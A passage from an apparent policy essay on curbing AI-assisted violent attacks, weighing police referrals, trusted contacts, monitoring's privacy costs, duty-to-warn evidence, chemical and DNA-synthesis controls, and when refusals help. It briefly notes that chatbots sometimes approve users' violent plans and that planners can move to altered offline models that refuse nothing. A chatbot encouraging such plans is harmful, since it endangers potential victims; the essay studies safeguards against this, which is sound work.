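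A company could also alert somebody close to the user, who would act as one of Felson's handlers. OpenAI already notifies parents in rare cases if a teenager whose account is linked to theirs shows signs of acute distress. In April, it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. These features are for people who may need support. Somebody planning an attack has little reason to name a contact, though he might have named one months earlier, before he had anything to hide.

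Monitoring reduces privacy even when nobody raises an alarm. Software must scan everyone's conversations to find a few dangerous ones, and employees then read some that turn out to be innocent. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. An opinion article in the Epoch Times objects to making chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police, and criticizes the bill's unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. A company that fears a fine for failing to report more than a complaint from a wrongly reported user will tend to report too much. The bill would not require companies to monitor proactively for all harmful content, but a company that has to intervene in emergencies has a strong reason to look for them.

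The most serious objection is that monitoring could stop people from asking for help. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because he thinks nobody else will know. If he expects a police visit, he may tell no one. There is some evidence of this from therapy. A California court ruled in the 1976 Tarasoff case that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens, and many states later passed laws on the subject. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws had increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients.

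That estimate compares states that differ in other ways, and it may not apply to chatbots, which aren't therapists. Some people who confide in a chatbot get approval for their plans, so it might be better if they stopped confiding in it. But nobody seems to have measured how users respond to the possibility of a referral, though companies could learn a good deal by surveying them.

Reporting users to the police can also make refusals less effective. If people know that a company may report them, the most careful planners have another reason to move to an offline model, where the company can't refuse their requests or see what they ask. Companies therefore have good reason to set a high threshold for calling the police and to tell users plainly what it is.

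### Controlling materials

An attacker with an altered open model still has to get materials from someone. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations without a licence. Sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. These rules increase the attacker's effort and risk, and they make shop assistants guardians.

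The nearest equivalent for biology is DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make custom DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many of the larger companies do this voluntarily, through a consortium founded in 2009. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it called for a revision of those rules in a May 2025 executive order. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025. A voluntary system has the same weakness as refusals by AI models, since an attacker turned away by careful suppliers can still buy from a careless one.

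The record supports controls on materials fairly well. Weakened fertiliser delayed Anders Breivik, and casualties from lone attackers' bombs in the United States fell after the Oklahoma City bombing. In both cases, though, attackers could turn to guns instead.

An epidemic weapon has no such easy substitute. In Righetti's model, halving the share of capable people who succeed in practice would halve the yearly risk of an epidemic, from about 1.0% to 0.5% in the AI scenario, whichever AI system the attackers had used. Nobody knows whether better screening could achieve that much, and it would do little to stop an insider who already has the organism in his laboratory.

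### Matching the safeguard to the attack

Willingness limits attacks with knives, cars or guns already in the home much more than skill does, so refusing to answer technical questions will prevent few of them. AI companies can help more by making sure that chatbots don't encourage a user who talks about killing, noticing when he keeps returning to the subject, and reaching somebody who can intervene. If he has a gun, that person may also be able to remove it. OpenAI's plan to give all users less detail about past mass attacks could also help, since attackers copy one another, although news reports will still supply most of what they want to know.

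Capability matters more for bombs and chemical weapons, and most of all for biological ones. For these weapons, it makes sense to reserve detailed help for people who can show a legitimate need, even though that means refusing many who ask innocently. Controls on materials should accompany refusals, because they still work when someone switches to a model that doesn't refuse. This combination is justified, even if refusals are imperfect, if they delay a plotter long enough for him to give up, make a mistake or attract attention.

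Cybercrime is closer to the second group, but the attacker's materials are mostly online and an AI agent can do the work for him. Companies that sell agents can monitor what the agents do as well as what users ask for. The intruder Amazon investigated would have failed at most of his targets if their owners had taken basic precautions.

Noticing is useful for complex weapons too, since they take longer to prepare, though AI may shorten that time.
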